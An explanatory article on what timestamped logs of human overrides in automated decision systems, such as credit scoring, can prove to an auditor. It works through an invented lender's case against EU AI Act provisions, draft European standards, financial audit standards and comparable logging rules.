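# Timestamped logs of human overrides as audit evidence in automated decision systems

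## What an override log is and what an auditor wants from it

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases, such as loan applications, insurance claims or job applications. Many organisations that run one also employ people who can change its output. An override log lists these changes in time order, recording who made each one, when, and what the decision was before and after. Organisations offer the log to auditors, regulators and courts as proof that people intervene. How much it proves depends on what the entries contain and what the auditor is trying to establish.

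Tarn Credit, an invented lender, buys its scoring software from another firm. Under the EU's AI Act, the firm that develops the software and places it on the market is the provider, and Tarn Credit, which uses it, is the deployer. On 3 March 2026 an applicant asks for €8,000 and the system recommends refusal. The case appears on a reviewer's screen at 10:12:05. The reviewer approves the loan at 10:15:45, and two seconds later the system writes an entry: case 4471, output "refuse", decision "approve", reviewer R-14, reason "income evidence", and the time.

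A timestamp is the date and time that a system attaches to a record, and this entry could have two. The event time is when the reviewer acted, 10:15:45. The recording time is when the system wrote the entry, 10:15:47. A gap of two seconds between them is harmless, unlike one of three weeks. The review time is the 3 minutes and 40 seconds between the case appearing and the reviewer deciding. An auditor can calculate it only if the system also recorded when the case appeared.

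R-14 reviewed twelve recommended refusals that morning and agreed with eleven. The override log has one entry for the morning, because agreeing with the system is not an intervention. There would be twelve review records, because the system makes one whenever a person reviews an output, whatever the person decides. An auditor who has only the override log cannot tell one change in twelve from one change in four hundred, and many disputes about override rates stem from this.

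### Four ways to intervene

"Override" can mean any human intervention against a system's output, as in "override log", or one particular kind of intervention. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, uses the narrower sense. Its English version, published by the German standards institute DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists override as one of four intervention functions, alongside disregard, reverse, and transition to a safe state. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, and the wording may change.

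The four come from the AI Act. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it in a safe state. The article does not define these verbs, so the definitions below use their ordinary meanings.

To disregard an output is to decide the case without using it. If R-14 had set the recommendation aside unread and worked from the payslips, that would have been a disregard, even though R-14 might still have refused the loan. Because the final decision can match the output, comparing the two may not reveal a disregard. The log therefore needs a deliberate record, either a mark by the reviewer that the output played no part or, where the screen hides the output until someone asks for it, a record that nobody asked. Disregard is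 therefore easy to forget. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of guiding questions for checking hiring systems against the Act, includes disregard among the things overseers should be able to do, but its question about logging mentions only override and reversal.

An override in the strict sense replaces the system's output with a different decision. Case 4471 is an example, logged as two different values with a name and a time. But if the system had recommended a loan of €8,000 and R-14 had reduced it to €7,500, the same kind of record could be describing either a new decision or an adjustment to the system's. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for work that people and AI agents share, has an optional flag to show whether a reviewer refined the agent's decision or substituted another, because the two events otherwise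 produce records with the same structure.

A reversal undoes a decision that has already taken effect. If Tarn Credit had sent the refusal letter on Tuesday and a supervisor had granted the loan on Thursday, the file would hold two decisions on one case, and the applicant might meanwhile have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. To tell a reversal from an override, the auditor needs to know when the refusal took effect.

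A transition to a safe state stops the system itself. At Tarn Credit, scoring would halt and new applications would queue for manual decision. The record of this event includes who stopped the system, when, what happened to the applications in progress, and who restarted it. Because the record is about the system rather than any one case, a log with one row per loan has no place for it.

Regulators and researchers differ on whether to separate disregard, override and reversal. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, groups the three in its guide as a person's autonomy to decide, and treats stopping the system as a further requirement. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, reports a gap unless a system supports each of the three independently and within the time available for a response. For logging, separating them seems right, because a system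 that can only record overrides will produce a log with no reversals, even if people made some.

### Having to act, and being able to

At Tarn Credit, a reviewer must sign every refusal letter before it goes out. When the system recommends an approval below €10,000, it issues the approval itself 30 minutes later unless someone at the review desk stops it. Those 30 minutes are the intervention window, the period in which a person could still change the outcome.

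Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by their causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop when the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or modify them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine. Because the label describes a process rather than a job, R-14 is a gate for refusals and a switch for small approvals.

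In this scheme, the order of review and sending matters, not the time between them. If Tarn Credit held a week's decisions until someone reviewed them on Friday, the reviewer could still change each one. If it sent them as they were made and someone reviewed them on Friday, the review could improve next week's decisions, but any errors in this week's would have to be reversed.

The distinction changes what an auditor can infer from a missing entry. With a gate, every refusal letter should have a review record, so a missing one means that the log is faulty or that a letter skipped review. With a switch, a week of small approvals may go out without any log entries, either because someone watched every one and found nothing to stop or because nobody was watching. Baum and Laux point out that much of effective oversight consists of watching without stepping in, which makes no causal difference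 to the particular output. A log of interventions therefore does not record a good part of a watcher's work.

Logging the absence of an override is a partial remedy. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft on logging from the European Committee for Standardization, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, Tarn Credit could log "window closed, no intervention" for each small approval, with the name of whoever was on duty. The auditor would then know that someone was on duty, but not whether they were watching the approvals.

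### What makes a record into evidence

Engineers mostly keep logs to find out what a system did. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for networks of AI agents, separates such logs from audit records, which it treats as evidence subject to rules for retention, access, integrity and accountability. Financial auditors have worked with rules of this kind the longest. Their standards concern company accounts, but the vocabulary applies fairly well to override logs.

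The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards for public companies in the United States. Its current standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, defines the term as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion, including information that contradicts management's account. A customer complaint about a review that never took place is therefore as much evidence as the log is. The international counterpart, ISA 500, is under revision. The IAASB (2026), which issues it, proposed a new definition of audit evidence in August and is taking comments until 15 December.

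The American standard sets two tests. The evidence must be appropriate, which means both relevant and reliable, and there must be enough of it.

Relevance is the connection between a piece of information and what the auditor is testing. It depends partly on which direction the auditor works in. An auditor who picks entries from Tarn Credit's log and looks up each loan file will learn whether the logged overrides happened, but won't find overrides that nobody logged. To find those, the auditor has to start from the loan files and look for the matching log entries.

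Under the PCAOB standard, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source rather than from inside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than indirectly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. An override log initially ranks low on all three criteria because the company under audit produces it, stores it, and usually hands over an export. The standard still allows such evidence, but directs the auditor to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them, and then to judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

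Sufficiency is the quantity of audit evidence. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises and less corroboration as the quality improves, but more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. This limit matters especially for logs because they are easy to produce in bulk. If an entry consisting of a login and the word "approve" is weak evidence of a careful review, fifty thousand such entries are weak evidence too.

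The auditor uses this evidence to test a control, which is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as human review. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing internal controls, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. The design is effective if the control would meet its objectives when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. The operation is effective if the control works as designed and the person performing it actually has that authority and competence. Implementation comes between the two, and PCAOB's *AU Section 319*, an archived standard, describes it as whether controls "have been placed in operation".

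At Tarn Credit, the design is a rule that a reviewer checks every recommended refusal against the applicant's documents. The design would be poor if reviewers had no access to those documents. Implementation means that the software holds back refusal letters and that reviewers have a working "approve" button. Operating effectiveness means that reviewers did the checking and had the authority to disagree over the months under audit. The entry for case 4471 is decent evidence that the button worked on 3 March, but weak evidence of how reviewers worked over the whole audit period.

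A commentary on the legal site Mondaq applies the same separation to the standard phrase that AI outputs "shall be subject to human review", and adds that records of a control are not the control itself. Its example is a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has several hundred items to clear by the end of the day. That reviewer may have the same permissions as one who has time to disagree, yet work under a quite different control.

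### The five questions

An auditor who receives Tarn Credit's log has five things to find out:

1. Did an intervention happen?
2. When did it happen?
3. Who intervened, and with what authority?
4. Is the record whole and unaltered?
5. Did the person exercise judgement?

If the entry for case 4471 is genuine, the auditor can use it to answer the first question. The system's output was "refuse", the decision was "approve", and a reviewer's account made the change. The entry also gives a time, though from Tarn Credit's own clock. It only partly answers the third question, because "R-14" identifies an account but the entry doesn't show who was using it or whether that person could approve €8,000. No single entry can answer the fourth question. CEN's draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and a log is complete only if it has an entry for every intervention that happened.

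The fifth is harder because two very different reviews can leave the same entry, down to the second. In one, R-14 opens the payslips, sees that the system missed a second salary, and approves the loan. In the other, a manager has asked the desk for more approvals before the end of the quarter, and R-14 takes a phone call with the case open on the screen, then clicks "approve" and picks "income evidence" from the menu.

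*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) defines when a record E is enough to answer a question D. It is enough only if a procedure f exists such that f(E) gives the true answer in every case within the question's scope. Here E is identical on both mornings but the true answer differs, so no such f exists. Better analysis of the entry won't help, and neither will stronger protection against tampering, since nobody has tampered with anything.

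Janssen's own example is closer to the third question, whether a human was able to intervene. An auditor can't answer that from a bare log of actions, times and permissions either, because the log doesn't show what authority the person had at that moment or how much time they had to use it. Janssen argues that a record must include both, but that this is necessary and not sufficient, since a record can have the right fields and false contents. So far the argument is purely logical. Janssen has designed an experiment in which expert panels try to answer such questions from less and more detailed records, but has not reported results.

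The criterion also covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether R-14 opened the payslips, which a system could record. To evaluate whether R-14 weighed them properly, an auditor has to go outside the log. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining figures, such as rejection rates and time spent on reviews, with a qualitative reading of individual cases. For case 4471, an auditor would pull the payslips and check for a second salary.

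## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The entry for case 4471 has a recommendation, a decision, a reviewer, a reason and a time. No article of the EU's AI Act lists those five facts. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and Article 14 requires that people can overrule such systems, but only one clause connects the two, and it concerns tools such as face recognition. Tarn Credit's system counts as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists software that assesses a person's creditworthiness. An auditor should know that the system's duty to log overrides is an inference, though probably a sound one, and that the Act does not state it.

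### Article 12 and the biometric exception

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The second paragraph limits this to events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to post-market monitoring (the provider's checks on a system after selling it), and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. Neither paragraph mentions overrides, reviewers or human oversight, and neither requires an entry to contain a time or any other specific field.

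The third paragraph lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. For each use, the log must include the start and end dates and times, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

That last item connects the logs to human oversight. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If a camera system matches a face to a watch list, and one reviewer confirms the match while the other rejects it, the log must identify both reviewers. Article 12(3) does not require the log to show which of them rejected the match, or when, because the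 required start and end times are for the use of the system, not for the checks. An auditor may therefore be unable to find the override even in a log that meets the Act's most detailed logging rule.

### Reading overrides into the text

Article 14 describes what a system must let people do, so a system with a working override button would satisfy it even if it kept no record of overrides. To conclude that overrides must be logged, a reader has to argue that an override is an event relevant to one of the three purposes in Article 12.

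The post-market monitoring duty is the strongest basis for arguing that providers must record overrides. Article 72, which AESIA (2025) reproduces in its guide to records, requires the provider to collect data that allow it to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2. That section includes Article 14, so the provider must keep checking that people can overrule the system. Records of people doing so are obvious evidence, but a provider could instead test the override button every quarter without ever seeing a customer's override.

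The deployer's duty to monitor is a less certain basis for requiring override logs. Article 26(5), in the European Commission's *Article 26* text, requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If the vendor instructs Tarn Credit to track how often reviewers reject recommendations, the software has to record enough to count the rejections. Without that instruction, Article 26(5) provides little basis for requiring such a record.

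The remaining purpose is to identify risk. If R-14 and colleagues keep overriding recommended refusals because the system misses second salaries, the pattern may show that the system treats some applicants unfairly. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. An override log could alert Tarn Credit to such a risk, but only if the entries gave reasons, because a count alone would show that reviewers disagree with the system but not why.

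The biometric list seems better read as a minimum for one kind of system, which adds to the second paragraph without narrowing it for other systems. The textual objection is that the legislators included the people who verify results in that list but did not do the same for lending, so lending logs need not record overrides. But leaving overrides out would be hard to defend where a human reviewer is the main safeguard. This reading supports only including an entry for each override, and what the entry should contain remains open.

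The argument is also stronger for some interventions than for others. Stopping the system is an event in its operation on any reading, and an override entered on the system's own screen is almost as clear. A reversal is less certain because a supervisor may grant the loan two days later in a different program, leaving the scoring system with nothing to record automatically. A disregard is the least certain of the four because Article 12 is about tracing how the system functions, and a reviewer who ignores the output may not touch the system at all.

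Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires only that deployers assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Practical advice tends to go further. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, before the deadline in its title moved, lists five items as evidence of oversight: a named reviewer, their decision authority, an intervention trigger, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The association inferred this list, though an auditor may well ask for all five.

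### Six months, and whose logs

The Act's rules on keeping logs are more definite than its rules on what the logs must contain. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent that they control those logs. The retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, although other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change it.

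The duty applies to "automatically generated" logs, so it would cover Tarn Credit's override entries, which its system writes itself. If another lender's reviewers worked in separate loan-processing software, that software would record their overrides, and the lender could argue that the record was not a log of the high-risk system. If the vendor hosted Tarn Credit's log and so controlled it, Article 19 would require the vendor to keep it, and Tarn Credit might depend on its contract for access.

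The six-month minimum is short for an audit. If it had applied to case 4471 and Tarn Credit had kept the entry no longer than required, the company could have deleted it in early September 2026. An auditor who arrived in January 2027 to examine the whole of 2026 would find entries only from July onwards. The Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" but gives no method for working it out. For credit scoring, that period is arguably much longer than six months, because a loan can run for years and an applicant may complain late.

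Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, and they meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in that law. If Tarn Credit is one of these institutions, its auditor has to look in financial services law for the retention period.

### When the rules start

None of these four articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. Under the amended Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

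Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then only if the design of those systems changes significantly from the relevant date onwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Tarn Credit was already using its software in March 2026, so these logging rules may never apply to it if the vendor does not change the design significantly. An auditor can use Article 12 as a benchmark for Tarn Credit's 2026 log, but cannot report a breach of the article. Tarn Credit's duties under data protection and financial law do not depend on these dates.

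Lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. They wrote in the recitals to the amending regulation that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards matter more than usual for override logs because the Act leaves so much of what the logs must contain unspecified.

### The draft standards

A company that follows a harmonised European standard can be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, once the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal. The three standards relevant to override logs are still drafts. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, says that for the two on logging, the international bodies ISO and IEC write the technical specification, and the European committee builds on it and maps it to the Act.

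ISO/IEC 24970, the international specification for logging in AI systems, is the furthest along. The 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, also lists it as a final draft.

The contents list in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German edition of the 2025 draft, groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation has six sub-headings, including software errors and user requests, and automated monitoring has five, including unwanted bias and model drift. Human oversight has none, and the next clause begins on the same page, so the draft covered it only briefly.

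VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes the human oversight trigger for log entries as interventions by users or operators, which would include overrides. The information it lists for the entry mostly suits a technical fault: error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The list also includes time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs, but not the decisions before and after an override. A provider could add these, since VDE notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema.

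The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, went to enquiry in May 2026, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. The enquiry draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements. The contents list DIN published in June follows the purposes in Article 12, with one clause for events that help the deployer monitor the system. It also lists tables of traceability levels and events to log. The only heading about the people who check results is in the biometric part.

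The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, followed in August. The contents list from DIN includes the four intervention functions, a clause on the reaction timeframe, and another for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Its only heading about documenting reviews is again in the biometric part, though a closing clause covers instructions and technical documentation.

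In December 2025 AESIA still listed prEN 18229-1 as a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Logging and oversight are now in separate drafts, and override logs fall under both. One draft might specify the override button and the other the log, with neither requiring that pressing the button create a log entry. The drafts' headings are weak evidence of such a gap, though, and the logging draft's table of events would be a natural place to list human interventions.

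### The Spanish guides

AESIA's guides to records and to human oversight describe an override record more plainly than the Act does. They came out of a Spanish programme in which companies prepared for the Act under official supervision. The guides are not legally binding and are meant to help until harmonised standards are ready. Both were revised on 10 December 2025, before the July amendment.

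In its oversight guide, AESIA expects the system to record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally carried out. This applies whether a person approves each action beforehand or can reverse it afterwards. An auditor can find overrides by comparing the two actions. If the system records both even when they match, the auditor also has the review records needed to calculate an override rate.

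The oversight guide refers readers to the records guide for details. The records guide's general list has nineteen attributes that a record can contain, including a unique identifier, the date and time of each action, the model version, the input data and the outputs. A person's final decision is not on the list, although a catch-all item covers whatever the record needs to serve as evidence. The guide's sample record for a system that evaluates employees for promotion does include the assessors' comments, the promotion decision and the justification for it. The part of the guide headed "Human oversight" is mostly about detecting serious incidents, and its closest example to an override is a doctor changing an insulin dose.

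AESIA repeats the six-month minimum retention period and adds that someone must authorise and document each destruction of records. Nobody may destroy records involved in legal proceedings until their deletion is authorised.

### Two rules that are more exact

UN Regulation 157 specifies what a record of human action must contain for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself within its lane. The car must have a data storage system that records when the driver takes over and whether they did so with the off switch, by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Steering counts as an override only if it exceeds a threshold designed to rule out accidental nudges.

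Each entry has a flag for the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date, the time and the software version. The time must include the time zone, be given to the second and be accurate to within one second. The car also records when it asked the driver to take over, so an investigator can work out how long the driver took to respond. It must also record when it reduced or suppressed the driver's input, a requirement with no counterpart in the AI Act. At Tarn Credit, the equivalent would be an entry showing that R-14 clicked "approve" and the software refused to accept it. An auditor checking whether reviewers can intervene would want to see that entry, but a log of successful overrides would omit it.

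The regulation can be this precise because investigators only need to know whether the car or the driver was in control at a given moment, and sensors can detect a hand turning a wheel. The required fields do not include the driver's identity or reason for taking over. How long the data must remain available depends on national and regional law. When the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest.

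21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions under which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones, for example from drug manufacturers. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail showing the date and time when operators create, modify or delete a record. Changes must not obscure the earlier information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

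Part 11's ban on obscuring earlier values is its most useful requirement for override logs. If a laboratory analyst changes a result from 4.9 to 5.1, both numbers must stay readable. If Tarn Credit stored only the current decision for case 4471, the file would show "approve" and nobody could tell that the system had recommended refusal. Part 11 also requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval, so "R-14" alone would not be enough.

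Part 11 does not specify how precise timestamps must be, and its audit-trail clause does not require companies to record the reason for a change. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it intended to use enforcement discretion over the audit-trail requirement, but it still expected companies to follow the other rules that required them to keep the records.

The table compares these rules and drafts by what each asks for when a person intervenes, or by the nearest event it covers.

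| Rule or draft | Event | Required fields | Time precision | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems generally | Events relevant to risk, post-market monitoring or operation; overrides only by inference | None listed | None set | At least six months; for some financial institutions, as part of their financial-law documentation |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Each use of the system | Start and end, reference database, matching input, people who verified the result | Date and time, no unit set | At least six months |
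| ISO/IEC 24970 draft, as VDE summarises it | Interventions by users or operators | Time stamp, component identifier, user ID where privacy permits, error details | No unit given | Long-term only where regulation or law requires it |
| AESIA guides (not binding) | A person's final action on an output | Recommended: proposed action, final action, date and time | Date and time, no unit set | At least six months, longer if the purpose requires it |
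| UN Regulation 157 | Driver override or switch-off | Event flag, reason, date, time, software version | To the second, accurate within one second | Set by national or regional law; oldest entries overwritten first |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Creating, changing or deleting an electronic record | Date and time of the action, with earlier values still readable | Date and time, no unit set | At least as long as the record itself |

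## Deciding what each entry must contain

Under most of these rules, the organisation that keeps the log decides what an override entry contains. Tarn Credit's original entry for case 4471 leaves several of the auditor's questions open, including what authority R-14 had.

Some of the missing facts exist elsewhere in the company, so Tarn Credit could leave the auditor to collect them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such a search at an imagined bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads to find out which version was running, with what settings and on whose approval. The paper *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a reader should be able to understand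 the decision from one record made at the time. The entry for case 4471 would need nine more fields to meet that standard.

### The entry, field by field

The case number connects the entry to the loan file. Because people can intervene in a case several times, each event also needs its own identifier, and a later entry should refer to the earlier one. If a supervisor reversed R-14's approval on Thursday, Tarn Credit should add a second entry and leave the first unchanged. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) includes this rule in a proposed data format with one record for each automated decision. The software seals each record when writing it and puts any later information in a new record that refers to the original.

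The sequence number gives the entry's position in the log, so an auditor who finds 20,318 followed by 20,320 knows an entry is missing. This works only if the numbers rise by exactly one. Solozobov's format requires them to increase but not to be consecutive, so a gap there could be harmless. An override that the system never logged has no number, so it leaves no gap.

The system version has to cover settings as well as the model. If Tarn Credit raised the minimum score from 600 to 620, the same model would recommend more refusals. *ComplianceAtlas* treats a log with no link to the system version as a compliance gap in its own right. It also lists six mandatory fields: system identifier, timestamp, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags. The AI Act contains no such list for lending systems, and the six fields do not include the person's decision, so a log could contain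 them all without showing any overrides.

The entry also needs the system's original output, in a field that the reviewer's decision cannot overwrite. It should separately record what the reviewer saw, because the screen may have left out some of that output. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, commenter Royce Priem argues that this information exists only at the moment of decision and that nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. That is slightly too strong, since a company that kept every version of its screens and data could rebuild most of a display, but listing the items on the screen at the time is much easier.

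*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care with AI agents, comes close to recording this. It stores pointers to the patient's data and a fingerprint of the context, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change. An auditor can use them to reconstruct what the system had, but a doctor who approved its proposal might have seen only a summary. Solozobov's format has no field for the reviewer's screen. Tarn Credit's entry should list what was on the screen and which documents R-14 opened. An auditor could then tell the morning when R-14 found the second salary from the one when R-14 was on the phone and never looked, although R-14 could also open a payslip without reading it.

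"R-14" is a pseudonym, and Tarn Credit needs a separate staff register to connect it to a person. The entry should also give R-14's authority as it stood on 3 March. If Tarn Credit cut R-14's limit from €15,000 to €5,000 in June, an auditor who looked up the limit in December would wrongly conclude that R-14 had no right to approve €8,000 in March. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for banks' security teams that handles this well. Every task carries a record of the user's role and permissions, with a creation and an expiry time. The software blocks any step outside those permissions and logs the refusal along with the rule the step would have broken. At Tarn Credit, the log would include any click on "approve" that the software rejected.

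An entry needs the time when the case appeared on the reviewer's screen, as well as the event and recording times. Solozobov's format includes a "time to override", but this runs from the system's output to the person's action. If the system scored case 4471 at 09:40:00 and the case then waited in a queue, the time to override would be 35 minutes and 45 seconds, even though R-14 had the case on screen for less than four minutes. An auditor's trust in any of these times depends on the clocks that produced them.

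The last field shows whether the reviewer could still change the outcome. In a worked example by Fatouros and colleagues, an agent examines a suspicious email asking for a transfer of €184,000, recommends holding the payment and drafting an incident notification, and marks both steps as reversible. Tarn Credit needs to record whether the outcome could still be changed at the moment R-14 decided. On 3 March the software was still holding the refusal letter, so R-14 could prevent the refusal rather than reverse it.

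The entry below includes these additions. The new details are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Entry for case 4471 | Audit question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 4471 | Did an intervention happen? |
| Event | 4471-1, no earlier event | Did an intervention happen? |
| Sequence number | 20,319 | Is the record whole? |
| Kind of event | Override | Did an intervention happen? |
| System version | Model 5.1, settings of 17 February 2026 (minimum score 600) | Did an intervention happen, and against what? |
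| Original output | Refuse €8,000, score 587 | Did an intervention happen? |
| Shown to the reviewer | Recommendation, score, application form, list of payslips; February payslip opened at 10:12:40 | Did the person exercise judgement? |
| Reviewer | R-14 | Who intervened? |
| Authority at the time | May approve up to €15,000, valid from 1 January 2026 | With what authority? |
| Decision | Approve €8,000 | Did an intervention happen? |
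| Reason | Code "income evidence"; "February payslip shows a second salary that the score left out" | Did the person exercise judgement? |
| Case appeared | 3 March 2026, 10:12:05 | When, and did the person exercise judgement? |
| Event time | 3 March 2026, 10:15:45 | When did it happen? |
| Recording time | 3 March 2026, 10:15:47 | When, and is the record unaltered? |
| Could the outcome still change? | Yes, refusal letter on hold until sign-off | With what authority? |

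### Was a human able to intervene?

Designers are most likely to leave out the fields for authority and the chance to change the outcome, because a log of actions seems to work without them. Janssen gives a general argument for including them, which concerns yes-or-no findings about whether an event in some legal category stands in some relation to another event. A record can support such a finding only if it contains both a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category, and the relation itself, such as who had authority over what at that moment or which information came from where.

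Janssen gives the example of two AI agents in one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read the documents, that the second sent a message, and that the company permitted both actions. The legal question is whether anything in the message came from the documents, and the log does not record this.

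The question "was a human able to intervene?" works the same way. Suppose Tarn Credit's system approves a €6,000 loan on case 4502 and issues it at 11:30:00. A bare log records the action (issue loan), the time, and that the system had permission, since it may issue loans below €10,000 by itself. Perhaps the case appeared at the review desk at 11:00 and R-14 was on duty with the right to stop it. Or perhaps R-14 was on duty but the right to stop loans had expired the night before. The log has the same row for both, so an auditor can't tell from it whether R-14 was able to stop the loan.

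The permission in the log applies to the system's action, but is easily mistaken for evidence of what R-14 could do. To answer the question, the record must also include R-14's authority between 11:00 and 11:30 and the times when the intervention window opened and closed. It must also identify R-14 as a person with an oversight role, not an automated account, and classify pressing "stop" as an intervention.

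Even then, someone has to decide what counts as being able to override. If a fault had kept case 4502 off the screen until 11:29:55, R-14 would have had the authority to override but only a five-second window to do it. Janssen requires the window to be "usable" but does not say how long that is. An organisation could set a minimum in advance, which would at least stop it from choosing one after a complaint.

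Janssen supports the criterion with four questions that cannot be answered from a bare log, defined as one containing only actions, times and permissions. Each answer depends on a fact that the log lacks. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion follows partly from how Janssen defines the bare log. The argument does not show how many real logs are that bare, and Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if records in use already contained both features.

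Janssen plans to test this criterion by having three panels of practitioners judge the same cases. One panel would use an action log, one a log that also traces where information came from, and one a record with both the relations and the legal typing. Panel members could answer "cannot determine". If the panel with only the action log did as well on relational questions as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of the July 2026 version, Janssen had not yet recruited the panels.

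The criterion doesn't require every fact to be in the entry itself, because Janssen allows any "functionally equivalent form". Tarn Credit could leave out R-14's limit if its permission system kept a dated history for as long as the log is retained. Copying the limit into the entry seems safer, since the two systems may have different owners and deletion rules.

### Why acceptances need entries

In March 2026 Tarn Credit receives 10,000 applications. The system sends 1,200 of them to reviewers, and the other 8,800 are small approvals that go out after 30 minutes unless someone stops them. At the end of the month there are 1,140 review records, and 57 of them are overrides.

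The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of reviews, here 57 out of 1,140, or 5%. For an auditor to calculate it, Tarn Credit has to log the 1,083 reviews in which the reviewer agreed with the system as well as the 57 overrides. Dividing by all applications instead gives 0.57%, which makes the reviewers look far more passive than they were, because most applications never reached them. Dividing by the 1,200 cases sent to reviewers gives 4.75%, but that treats the 60 cases without a review record as if reviewers had overridden none of them.

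Ojewale and colleagues make a similar point with an imagined health service where software drafts the notes of doctors' visits. The safety team notices delays in the recommended follow-up of abnormal test results and needs to know how often doctors accepted the software's suggestions with few edits, which a log of corrections would not show.

Solozobov's format covers most of what an entry needs. Each record must have a yes-or-no flag for whether a person overrode the system, even at the lowest of three levels of detail. But "no" can mean that a reviewer agreed or that nobody reviewed the decision. In Tarn Credit's March records, 9,943 would be flagged "no", and only 1,083 of those would be decisions a reviewer is known to have accepted. The format also forbids an override time when the flag is "no", and has no other field for when a reviewer agreed. A field with three values (overridden,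 accepted, not reviewed) and a review time for the first two would solve both problems.

Logging acceptances adds little work if the software does it, because the reviewer clicks "refuse" anyway and the system can add the times, the version and the authority. The extra work becomes noticeable when reviewers have to explain their decisions.

### Which reasons to ask for

R-14 chose "income evidence" from a menu. Codes like this are easy to count, and if most of the 57 overrides had the same code, Tarn Credit would have something specific to report to its vendor. But an auditor cannot check the code against the loan file, because the code does not identify the evidence or what the system got wrong. Mototsugu Shiraki, another commenter in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, writes that a rationale containing only the conclusion is "a label". Shiraki would also record the alternatives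 the person considered, the parts of the output they accepted, and what remained uncertain.

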